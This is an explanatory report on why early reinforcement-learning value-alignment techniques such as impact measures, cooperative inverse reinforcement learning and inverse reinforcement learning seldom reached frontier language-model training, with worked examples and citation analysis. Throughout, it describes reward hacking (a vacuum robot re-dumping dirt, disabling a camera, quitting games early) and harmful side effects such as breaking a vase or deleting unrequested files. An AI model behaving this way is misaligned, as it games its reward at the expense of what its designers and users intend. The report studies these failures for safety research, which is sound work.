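# Why so few value alignment techniques from early reinforcement learning research reached large-scale systems

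## How reinforcement learning and large-model training work

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Value alignment is the problem of making sure that such an agent pursues what people want. Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers proposed many techniques for this and tested most of them in simple games and simulated worlds. Most did not become a standard part of training large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. One that did learns a reward from people's judgements of which of two outputs is better.

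### A robot, a mess and a vase

In a simple example, a cleaning robot is in a room of six squares, arranged in two rows of three. The robot starts in the top left square, a mess lies in the top right, and a vase stands between them. The bottom row is empty. The robot can move one square at a time, and driving onto the vase's square breaks the vase.

Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. Here the state records where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. The designer sets the rewards, for example −1 for every move, to discourage delay, and +10 for reaching the mess. The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its actions. A policy can be as simple as "always go right", but in general it assigns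 a probability to every action in every state.

Agents usually give later rewards less weight than earlier ones. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the direct route takes two moves, with rewards of −1 and then −1 + 10 = 9, so from the start it is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The route around the vase takes four moves, with three rewards of −1 and then 9, so it is worth −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 0.729 × 9 = 3.85.

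These two figures are the Q-values of the robot's first move. The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. In symbols, when the outcome of a move is certain:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next state)

Going right has a Q-value of 7.1, and going down has a Q-value of 3.85. A learning agent starts with poor guesses of these numbers and corrects them after each move, using the reward it received and its current guess of the next state's value. Once the guesses are accurate, the best policy is to pick the action with the highest Q-value, so the robot goes right and drives over the vase.

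The learning worked, but the reward leaves out the vase, so the robot breaks it to save two moves. This is called reward misspecification, which means that the reward as written differs from what the designer wanted. If the designer subtracted 5 points for a broken vase, the direct route would be worth only 2.1 and the robot would go round. But that remedy covers only the harms that somebody thought of beforehand. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the source of the vase example, pointed out that a room holds many kinds of "vase", including electrical sockets and walls, and that penalising every possible disruption may not be feasible.

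A reward can also fail because of what it includes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a textbook example in which a vacuum robot earns reward for cleaning up dirt. The robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. Real agents have behaved similarly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) cites some that accumulated intermediate rewards without ever achieving the goal, and others that quit a game early to avoid losing points.

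### Value alignment and its agenda

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues defined value alignment as the requirement that an autonomous system's values match those of the humans around it, so that its actions help to maximise value for them. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) says more briefly that robots should optimise for what people want. In this work, "values" meant only a reward function that a person has in mind and cannot fully write down, and the research problem was how to get it into the machine. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats communicating a user's intentions efficiently as a key challenge. The user was normally one person, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups with competing objectives only as a possible extension.

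Much of the agenda came from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Amodei wrote with five colleagues from Google Brain, Stanford, Berkeley and OpenAI. They wrote about accidents, meaning cases where a designer had one task in mind and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sorted accidents by where the process went wrong, which gave them five problems. Public discussion at the time dwelt on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, but they thought a useful discussion didn't need such extreme scenarios.

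"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes five problems, using a cleaning robot as an example. Two come from a wrong objective: negative side effects, such as breaking a vase while cleaning, and reward hacking, such as switching off the camera when the reward is for seeing no mess. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are right but impractical to check often; the robot cannot ask the office staff about every stray object before throwing it away. The last two problems arise during learning even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing a disaster, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means coping when the world differs from the training environment, as when a robot trained in an office works on a factory floor.

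Amodei and colleagues proposed possible remedies and a first experiment for each problem. For side effects, the remedies included a penalty for changing the environment and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human and a machine work together towards a goal that only the human knows. The suggested experiment was a toy world where an agent has to move a block past randomly placed vases that it hasn't been told to avoid. They saw this as a first step before real environments, and ultimately wanted a side-effect penalty that transfers to entirely new applications.

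Later papers kept using the list of problems and the vase example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) repeats both and describes the 2016 paper as a landmark. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares the definitions of three of the original problems with real-world cases.

### Gridworlds, Atari games and simulated robots

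A typical experiment of the period took place in a world not much bigger than the six-square room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind, presented a set of such worlds covering eight safety problems. Each is a grid of at most ten by ten squares, where the agent can move in four directions for up to 100 steps. It loses 1 point per step and, in several of the worlds, gains 50 for reaching a goal square. The agent learns from these points, its visible reward R, but the experimenters grade it on a hidden performance function, R*, which also takes account of safety.

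In the side-effects world, a box takes the place of the vase. It blocks the way to the goal, and the quickest route pushes it into a corner, where it stays permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, which the agent could later undo. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that the quick route scores 45 on R, the reward the agent sees, but 35 on R*, the true score, which deducts 10 for a box in a corner. The longer route scores 43 on both, so an agent that sees only R will choose the quick one.

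Leike and colleagues trained two deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on these worlds. After some tuning, both collected the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score wherever the two scores differed. The researchers expected this because neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with what the reward left out. The experiment therefore reproduces the problem on a small scale but gives little idea of how often it would arise elsewhere. Leike and colleagues also warned that each hidden score suits one environment and may not carry over to other instances of the same problem. They defended the tiny worlds as minimal checks, arguing that an algorithm that misbehaves on a grid is unlikely to be safe anywhere more complicated.

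Atari games offered moving pictures and longer tasks. Amodei and colleagues suggested using them to study oversight, with an agent that sees its true reward only a few times and otherwise has to rely on the score shown on the screen. Simulated robots added physics. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Safety Gym, where robots such as Point, Car and Doggo move across a flat plane towards a goal while avoiding unsafe areas.

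In nearly all of this early work, the agent began with no knowledge of the world, experimenters could reset the world as often as they liked, and the set of possible actions was small. Researchers have since reused some of the test beds with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the 2017 grids as text, in a prompt containing only the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* adds office versions of the same dilemmas, including a database migration.

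### Making a frontier model in 2026

Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, begins with pretraining. The developer trains a large neural network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous quantity of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model encodes a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on what follows pretraining, gives the example of a question about the capital of France, to which such a model may respond with more questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

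All training after pretraining is called post-training. It normally starts with supervised fine-tuning, which continues next-token prediction on demonstrations, or prompts paired with good answers. The model learns to predict only the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, according to Lambert, and the open Tülu 3 recipe of 2024 used about a million, most of them machine-written.

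In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, something scores them, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring answers more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a network trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. In mathematics and programming, it can come from a check, such as comparing the result with a known solution or running the code. Lambert stresses how much this differs from textbook reinforcement learning, despite the shared vocabulary.

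| | Cleaning robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | The robot's square and the condition of the vase | The prompt |
| Action | One move | A whole answer |
| Reward | A formula that the designer writes | A reward model's score, or the result of a check |
| Length of a task | Several moves, with discounting | Usually one answer, without discounting |
| Policy at the start | Random | A pretrained model |

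The starting policy is already good, so developers want to improve it without damaging it. To do this, they need to measure how much it has changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is the average, over all possible outputs, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, with each output weighted by its new probability. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed.

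Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, one polite and one curt. The reference model, the version from before this stage of training, gives each a probability of 50%. The trained model gives the polite answer 90% and the curt one 10%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37.

A KL penalty subtracts a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Suppose the polite answer scores 1, the curt answer scores 0, and the multiple is 0.5. The reference model, which is polite half the time, averages 0.5 with no penalty. At 90% polite, the total is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.37, or about 0.72. At 100% polite, the divergence rises to 0.69 and the total drops to 0.65, so training settles close to 90%. The penalty matters because a reward model only approximates human judgement. Lambert notes that models optimized too far for its score can end up repeating themselves or switching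 languages at random.

Recipes in 2026 arrange these stages differently. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from China, trains a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, by supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then merges the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which a single student model writes its own answers and is trained to reduce the KL divergence between its probabilities and the specialists'. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) distills first, then applies reinforcement learning using reward models, automatic checks and success at whole tasks.

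The largest American developers publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and that its alignment work runs from choosing pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning, the final stage. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes post-training aimed at the values in a written constitution, and mentions paid workers who choose between outputs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction data, reinforcement learning data and human-preference data. These accounts are so brief that a technique's absence from them is only weak evidence that nobody uses it.

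### The puzzle

Amodei and colleagues named three trends that would make research on accidents more necessary: the growing promise of reinforcement learning, more complex agents and environments, and greater autonomy. All three have come about. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning takes up a growing share of the computing power that goes into frontier models. Those models now operate computers and carry out long tasks for their users. OpenAI tests its models for destructive actions such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions, which are the same kind of problem as Amodei and colleagues' example of a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box.

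Published recipes for training large models use demonstrations, reward models, automatic checks and distillation. They include neither penalties for side effects nor games in which the machine has to work out a human partner's hidden goal, though both techniques date from the gridworld years. Reward models came out of the same research in the same few years, and they are used nearly everywhere. The question is why reward models were adopted when the other techniques were not.

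## What counts as adoption, and what citations show

Whether a technique counts as adopted depends on what must survive of the original. This report calls a technique "carried over" if developers use it as its inventors described it, and "rebuilt" if they tackle the same problem by other means. A technique is "used elsewhere" if it plays no part in language models but is used in other systems, such as robots, and "dormant" if none of these applies.

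### Four outcomes

A technique counts as adopted if developers train frontier models using the step that set it apart from earlier work, even if other details of the first experiments have changed. For learning from human comparisons, that step is to train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs and then train the policy to score well on it. Developers still use this step, though they now apply it to chat answers and the early experiments used Atari games. For an impact measure, the step is to penalize the agent for how much it changes its surroundings compared with a baseline.

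A technique is rebuilt if developers pursue its aim by another method. Suppose a company wants its coding agent not to delete files that nobody asked it to touch. It could compare the file system before and after each task and reduce the agent's reward according to the difference, which would be an impact measure carried over. If it instead trained the agent on demonstrations of asking before deleting anything, the technique would be rebuilt, because the aim is the same but nothing in the training measures change against a baseline. A technique counts as rebuilt even if the replacement works poorly and the agent still deletes files.

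A technique is "used elsewhere" if it runs at scale in another kind of system, such as a fleet of robots, even if developers have also built a new method with the same aim for language models. It is "dormant" if it has no known large-scale use. Researchers may still publish on a dormant technique every year, and the label could change if a developer disclosed using it at scale.

Whether a technique counts as adopted depends on how broadly it is described. Inverse reinforcement learning covers nearly all of post-training, including next-token prediction on demonstrations, if it means learning what people want from what they do, but far less if it means computing the reward that best explains observed behaviour. Toner and Acharya (2022) faced a similar problem in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)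 at Georgetown University. They counted imitation learning, in which a robot watches a behaviour and tries to copy it, as reward learning, but called the decision borderline because much of the work didn't seem to lead towards richer reward functions. Narrow descriptions are more useful here, since almost every technique has succeeded under a broad one.

### Descent and reinvention

A later method descends from an earlier one if it demonstrably drew on it, meaning that its developers credit the earlier work for the step in question or reuse its formula or code. It is an independent reinvention if its developers met the same problem and worked out their own answer. The distinction matters for judging whether the early research was worth doing. Research that nobody uses in its original form may still have shaped later methods, but a reinvented method would have appeared without it.

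Similarity alone doesn't show that one technique came from another. An impact measure penalizes effects on the world that depart from a baseline. The KL penalty also uses a baseline, but it applies to the model's output probabilities, so a model that was already inclined to delete a database could do so with almost no increase in KL divergence.

A technique's influence is easier to trace when later authors keep its name. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, published by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, has successors whose titles show the connection. They include Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, both from 2022.

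### Reference lists, system cards and silence

A reference list shows which earlier work authors acknowledge drawing on, but authors also cite work to disagree with it or to show that they know the field. Where a citation appears therefore matters more than whether it appears. A citation beside the description of a training step is good evidence that the step came from the cited work, while one in a survey of related work shows only that the authors knew of the method.

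A missing reference is harder to interpret, because authors may have borrowed an idea secondhand or may think it too familiar to need a source. A training recipe from 2026 could use a reward model and cite only a textbook or another company's recent recipe. Reference lists therefore tend to understate the influence of the oldest work, especially that of the most successful methods.

System cards and technical reports show disclosed use. If a developer states that it trains on human preferences, that is close to conclusive. If it doesn't mention side-effect penalties, the strength of that omission as evidence depends on how much else it discloses. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a certain developer uses such a penalty, and that a developer using one would mention it in its system card only 30% of the time. If the card doesn't mention one, the chance falls only to about 7%. If the developer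 publishes a full training recipe, and would mention the penalty there 90% of the time, an omission lowers the chance to about 1%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an omission from a stage-by-stage account such as the DeepSeek-V4 report is stronger evidence than an omission from an American system card. However, the most detailed accounts come from companies that release their models' weights, which may not train as the leading American laboratories do.

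### What a citation count measures

Citation counts are the easiest evidence of adoption to collect, but the least direct evidence of use. In *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, Riedel and Deibel collected papers on the safety of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society profoundly) and recorded citation counts for nearly all of those that could have them. They warned that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and compared them to trending topics on Twitter, which are seldom the most important ones. A philosophy paper that mentions a method in passing adds to its citation count, but an engineer who trains a model with the method does not unless she also writes a paper that cites it.

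Citation counts from different databases can't be compared either. Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025), in *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, for titles, abstracts and keywords containing "AI safety" or "safe AI". They analysed 608 publications dating from 1995 to June 2025, which had 3,971 citations between them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) starts from four papers with more than 1,000 citations each on Google Scholar, so those four have more than the whole Scopus set. The gap is partly due to Google Scholar counting a wider range of documents, and partly to the search terms, because a paper can be central to the subject without using the phrase "AI safety".

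Those four papers are Christiano and colleagues' 2017 paper, the two 2022 papers that took up its method, and Anthropic's *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* treats them as the canonical works on value alignment and uses them as the starting point for a close reading of 94 papers. None of the four is about assistance games, side effects or norms learned from stories. Because the selection rested on expert judgement as well as citations, some papers on those subjects may still have 1,000 or more citations. But the selection suggests that by 2026 some researchers had come to use "value alignment" to mean learning from human feedback.

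Total counts also favour old papers, which have had longer to collect citations. Checking whether interest in a method has faded requires citations by year, adjusted for the growth of the field. Riedel and Deibel could not do this because their tool for collecting counts from Google Scholar did not record when each citation was made. The Scopus figures from Azmi and colleagues give a rough idea of the field's growth. The right-hand column shows how many citations a hypothetical paper cited 20 times in 2018 would need in each later year to keep pace.

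| Year | Scopus publications on "AI safety" or "safe AI" | Citations needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19 | 20 |
| 2019 | 31 | 33 |
| 2020 | 38 | 40 |
| 2021 | 47 | 49 |
| 2022 | 45 | 47 |
| 2023 | 86 | 91 |
| 2024 | 198 | 208 |

If the imaginary paper had received 60 citations in 2024, its yearly citations would have tripled, but its share of the field's attention would still have fallen by about 70%. Claims that a line of research "died" and that it "is still growing" can therefore both be true, depending on whether they refer to its share or its citation count.

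Even the growth of the field is uncertain. For 2019, Azmi and colleagues found 31 publications of every kind, while Riedel and Deibel found 92 papers on technical safety alone. Riedel and Deibel's total fell to 82 in 2020, and papers from organisations with an explicit safety focus fell from 73 to 50. They considered the pandemic, delays in finding recent papers, and a move towards blog posts, but found no convincing explanation. They also cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data.

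In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) found a similar drop and traced it to a fault in how the papers were collected. They had extended an existing list of preprints from 2020, and their data showed far fewer preprints after 2019. They suspected that the list had missed recent work, so they trained a classifier to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment papers cite. Given one of each at random, the classifier ranked the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They ran it on preprints in the AI category and added those that scored above 75%. The number of preprints then rose as fast as the number of forum posts. Technical alignment research therefore probably did not shrink just as language models took off, despite the drop in the earlier data.

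### Agent research and language-model research in 2022

Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what the field consisted of. They took 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish shorter pieces. A language model turned each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects received similar lists. They then grouped the texts with k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres among the texts, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. They settled on five groups, a choice they describe as partly subjective, and looked at who wrote the most in each group before naming it.

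| Group | Articles | Three most prolific authors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alignment: systems that act in an environment, usually trained by reinforcement learning | 567 | Levine, Abbeel, Dragan |
| Tool alignment: systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Steinhardt, Hendrycks, Hubinger |
| Value alignment: understanding and extracting human preferences | 670 | Armstrong, Byrnes, Christiano |
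| Alignment foundations: basic concepts and theory | 988 | Armstrong, Garrabrant, Demski |
| AI governance | 383 | Kokotajlo, Dafoe, Worley |

The groups add up to 3,201 articles, 356 more than the two collections contain, so their relative sizes are approximate. Still, agent alignment and tool alignment were about equally large. Researchers continued to do substantial work on reinforcement learning agents after language models arrived.

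However, none of the five most prolific writers on agent alignment was among the five most prolific on tool alignment. The agent list includes Abbeel, Dragan and Russell, who wrote the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Hadfield-Menell. Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences, was fourth on the tool list and third on the value list. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) repeats the five groups with its own examples. It puts assistance games, safe reinforcement learning and reward learning under agent alignment, and the alignment of large language models under tool alignment.

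This fits a simple account in which most of the early techniques belonged to one body of work and language models to another, so a technique had to move from the first to the second before anyone could use it in a frontier model. But Kirchner and colleagues grouped articles by similarity of wording, and they point out that articles in the same group need not share a method or an agenda. There may also be a great deal in common between articles in different groups, and the grouping can't establish that researchers in one group were unaware of work in the other.

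### Robots in the citation record

Toner and Acharya worked from citations instead of wording. They searched CSET's Map of Science, which groups research publications into clusters according to who cites whom, for three kinds of safety research: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, by which they meant methods that let a machine learn its objective instead of being given it. A keyword search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers used a relevant term and at least half were about AI. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters, then checked a random sample of papers and kept eight, which contained 15,197 papers. Three of the eight concerned reward learning.

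| Contents of cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant to reward learning |
|---|---|---|
| Robots that learn from people and work with them, mostly by watching demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback and demonstrations | 1,352 | 56% or 81% |
| People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 59% or 62% |

(Where the table has two figures, the study itself gives both, in different places.)

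All three clusters belong to research on human-robot interaction. Toner and Acharya knew of individual researchers who worked on reward learning because goals are hard to specify, but they judged that much of the work had other motives, such as making robots more responsive to their users. The three most cited works were also older than the alignment agenda: a 2009 survey of robots learning from demonstrations, and papers on inverse reinforcement learning from 2004 and 2000. A high citation count for inverse reinforcement learning therefore partly reflects interest from roboticists. It may be evidence that the technique was used elsewhere, but it is weak evidence of use in language models.

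The 2017 paper on human preferences is not among those three. Toner and Acharya drew their clusters before August 2021 and published in February 2022, the same year as InstructGPT. Someone using the most cited works in these clusters to predict which method developers would adopt would have chosen learning from demonstrations or inverse reinforcement learning. The 2017 paper may have been in another cluster, since Toner and Acharya warn that work on reward learning with deep networks could have been grouped with general papers on deep reinforcement learning.

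The study can't show how much attention the other techniques received. Its keywords for reward learning include "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "corrigibility", but no term for side effects, impact measures, assistance games or norms, so the search could easily have missed a small cluster of papers on side effects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did appear in a mixed cluster on the future of AI, where it was the second most cited work, behind Ray Kurzweil's popular book *The Singularity Is Near* and ahead of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Part of its fame evidently comes from readers who were discussing the future of AI rather than training agents.

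### "So few" compared with what?

To judge whether unusually few early value alignment techniques reached large-scale systems, we need to know how often comparable methods are adopted. Most research in any field never reaches a product, so the share might be just as small in computer vision or chemistry.

Nine well-known proposals can serve as test cases. One is learning a reward from human comparisons. Three come from largely the same group at Berkeley: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning; the off-switch game, which models when a machine would let a person turn it off; and inverse reward design, which treats a written reward as evidence of the intended one. Two, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, are impact measures. The other three, ethics shaping, learning norms from stories and the normative prior, are meant to give an agent social norms. If each method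 is defined narrowly, developers of frontier models are known to have adopted one of the nine, learning a reward from human comparisons.

One success in nine is about 11%. If a method of this kind normally has a 10% chance of becoming standard, a set of nine will contain one success or none about 77% of the time, so the result needs no special explanation. If the normal chance is 1%, the chance of even one success is only about 9%. The normal chance would have to be about 43% before one success or none became a one-in-twenty event. This arithmetic treats the nine methods as independent, but methods from the same group, or with the same weakness, tend to fail together, so the evidence for an unusual failure is even weaker.

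Probably nobody would defend 43% as a normal success rate. A great many papers compete for attention. Toner and Acharya counted over 1.9 million in clusters made up mostly of AI research, and estimated that safety accounts for less than 1% of the total. *The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory, likewise reports that safety research is growing fast but is still tiny beside the rest of AI. Within safety, *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020*, a LessWrong post, describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers, built by following citations outwards from about 350. Its author thinks that most of them are not substantive and that academics write them to earn citations. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues reviewed 172 recent articles on value alignment alone, and found that authors often use the term imprecisely.

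Those totals are poor denominators for an adoption rate. Many of the papers are surveys, critiques or small variations that nobody could deploy, and counting them would make adoption look low in any field. The nine proposals, by contrast, are on the list because people remember them, and remembered methods should be adopted more often than average. A fairer comparison would use other reinforcement learning methods from the same years that were equally well known and tested on similar games, but had no connection to safety. One good candidate is Rainbow, which DeepMind's researchers tried on their gridworlds along with one other agent. It was a leading method for Atari games, and it chooses actions by their Q-values. The published recipes for language models do not use it either. If most of its contemporaries also went unused, then the change from game-playing agents to language models explains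 much of the low adoption, both of safety techniques and of other methods built for the older kind of agent.

That comparison would be relevant to how many techniques failed, but a success rate can't explain why the technique that was adopted was a method for learning from comparisons rather than a penalty for side effects such as breaking vases.

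## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an older alternative to learning from human comparisons, works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour in a Markov decision process. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) traces the idea to Rudolf Kálmán, who studied it in 1964 as inverse optimal control.

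Inferring a reward from behaviour is appealing for value alignment because it can capture preferences that people would never think to mention in a reward function. In the room with the vase, someone who always walks round the vase shows that she wants it whole. Copying her steps would be little use to a robot in a room with a different layout, but a robot that infers that broken vases are bad can plan its own route in any room. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, mention this kind of transfer as a reason to learn a reward instead of copying behaviour. Another reason is that an agent with a reward can do better than the people it learned from.

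### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal, but real people sometimes take the worse route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by assuming that people usually choose well and sometimes don't. In their model, the probability of a path grows with the exponential of its total reward:

P(path) = exp(reward of the path) / (the sum of exp(reward) over all possible paths)

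Two paths with the same reward are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Many probability distributions would match the drivers' average use of each kind of road. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which adds as few assumptions as possible beyond that match, and the name comes from this principle.

Suppose a driver can get to work by motorway or by a back road, and she takes the motorway on 73% of trips. According to the formula, the ratio of the two probabilities is the exponential of the difference in reward, so the motorway's reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.

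With only two routes, the formula gives the reward gap directly. In larger problems, the algorithm has to start with a guess and correct it repeatedly. Applied to the two-route example, it might start with a gap of 0, which predicts that the driver takes the motorway half the time. The observed share is 0.23 higher, so the algorithm raises the motorway's reward by 0.23. The predicted share is now 0.56, which is still 0.17 too low, so the algorithm raises the gap to 0.40 and the prediction rises to 0.60. The corrections shrink as the prediction improves, and they stop when the predicted and observed shares match, at a gap of about 1.

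Ziebart and colleagues described each route by 22 numerical features, such as the miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. A route's reward was a weighted sum of these features. The algorithm raised each feature's weight if drivers used that feature more than the model predicted, and lowered the weight if they used it less.

They recorded the movements of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh for 12 weeks. They split the recordings into about 13,000 trips, threw out the short, circular and noisy ones, and tested the model on 7,403 trips not used to train it. For 53% of these, the predicted route covered at least 90% of the driver's actual route, measured by distance. A model that always chose the fastest route reached that level for 43%.

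### Noisy drivers and mistaken drivers

The inferred gap of 1 depends on how noisy the driver is. We can vary the noise by multiplying every reward in the formula by a number β. The original formula has β = 1, and a lower β means a driver who pays less attention to the difference between the routes. If β is 0.5, the gap has to be 2 to produce the same 73%.

She might also be systematically mistaken. Perhaps she remembers the motorway's good days and forgets the traffic jams, so she overrates it by 1.5 units. Her choices then reflect a perceived gap of 1, but the true gap is −0.5.

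| Assumption about the driver | Inferred advantage of the motorway | Better route for her |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat noisy (β = 1) | 1 | Motorway |
| Noisier (β = 0.5) | 2 | Motorway |
| Somewhat noisy, and overrates the motorway by 1.5 | −0.5 | Back road |
| Tends to choose what is worse for her (β = −1) | −1 | Back road |

All four rows fit the data equally well. Changing the amount of noise only rescales the reward, which matters if the reward has to be weighed against something else. For example, if a toll would cost her 1.5 units, the driver in the first row should avoid the motorway and the driver in the second should pay. A systematic mistake can reverse the conclusion, and a navigation app that ignored it would keep recommending the wrong road. Observing more trips wouldn't help, because it would only make the estimate of 73% more precise.

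### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Some of the ambiguity in IRL is harmless. Adding a constant to every route's reward, or doubling all the rewards, doesn't change how the routes rank. Other ambiguities depend on how we assume the driver chooses. If she always behaves optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains anything she does, because no route is worse than any other. The maximum-entropy model rules this out, because it predicts that a driver with no preference would take each road half the time.

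More varied observations can remove more ambiguities. The driver may like the motorway because it is fast or because it has no traffic lights, and her trips to work fit both explanations. Observing her in another city, where the fast road has traffic lights, could show which is right. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch worked out when this succeeds for agents with the kind of noise that Ziebart and colleagues assumed. It is enough to observe behaviour under the same reward with two different discount factors, or in environments that differ sufficiently.

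Armstrong and Mindermann described an ambiguity that may remain however varied the observations are. They modelled a person as a reward function, which contains her goals, and a planner, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would turn that reward into that behaviour, so an observer cannot learn anything about the reward from the behaviour without making assumptions about the planner. An agent that acts on a reward inferred in this way may do at least half as badly as the worst possible agent.

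The usual escape from such results is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found that it doesn't help. Three absurd explanations of the driver are about as short as any explanation can be:

- She has no goals, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
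- She earns a point for doing exactly what she does at each junction, and her planner always takes the point.
- She loses a point for doing exactly what she does, and her planner always chooses the worst option.

Each absurd explanation of a person's behaviour needs little more than a record of the behaviour itself. A reasonable explanation also has to include the person's biases in detail. One example is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. The explanation would have to specify how strong the effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that the reasonable explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Which is longer also depends on the programming language used to write them, since one could design a language in which the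 reasonable explanation is very short.

Another result does not rely on the conjecture. Reversing the sign of both the correct planner and the correct reward gives a pair that describes someone who wants the opposite of what the driver wants and always acts against their own wishes. This pair predicts the same behaviour, and its program is hardly any longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

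An assumption about people, for example that they mostly try to get what they want, can separate rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption and note that people must share many of them, because they often agree about who is being irrational. Their theorem rules out a machine that discovers human values from behaviour alone, however much data it has. It doesn't show that IRL is useless, because maximum-entropy IRL already contains such an assumption. The assumption also has to be good, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the true relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is very complex.

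Human comparisons have the same non-identifiability problem as the behaviour used in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Someone who compares two answers may prefer the longer one out of habit, or the flattering one out of vanity, and a reward model can't separate these choices from considered preferences. So non-identifiability is a serious problem for IRL, but by itself it can't explain why developers adopted comparisons instead of IRL.

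### A planning problem at every update

The two methods do differ in how much computation they need. To correct its guess at the reward, an IRL algorithm has to compute how a person with that reward would behave. This is an ordinary planning or reinforcement learning problem, and its answer changes whenever the guess does. The Google Maps paper notes that, with several notable exceptions, IRL algorithms have to solve such a problem at every step of training.

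With two routes to work this takes no time. In a city, the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so no computer can list them all. Ziebart and colleagues avoided the list by making two passes over the map:

1. The backward pass starts at the destination and gives each road segment a number, the sum of exp(reward) over all the ways of continuing from there. At each junction, a turn's probability is its share of the total.
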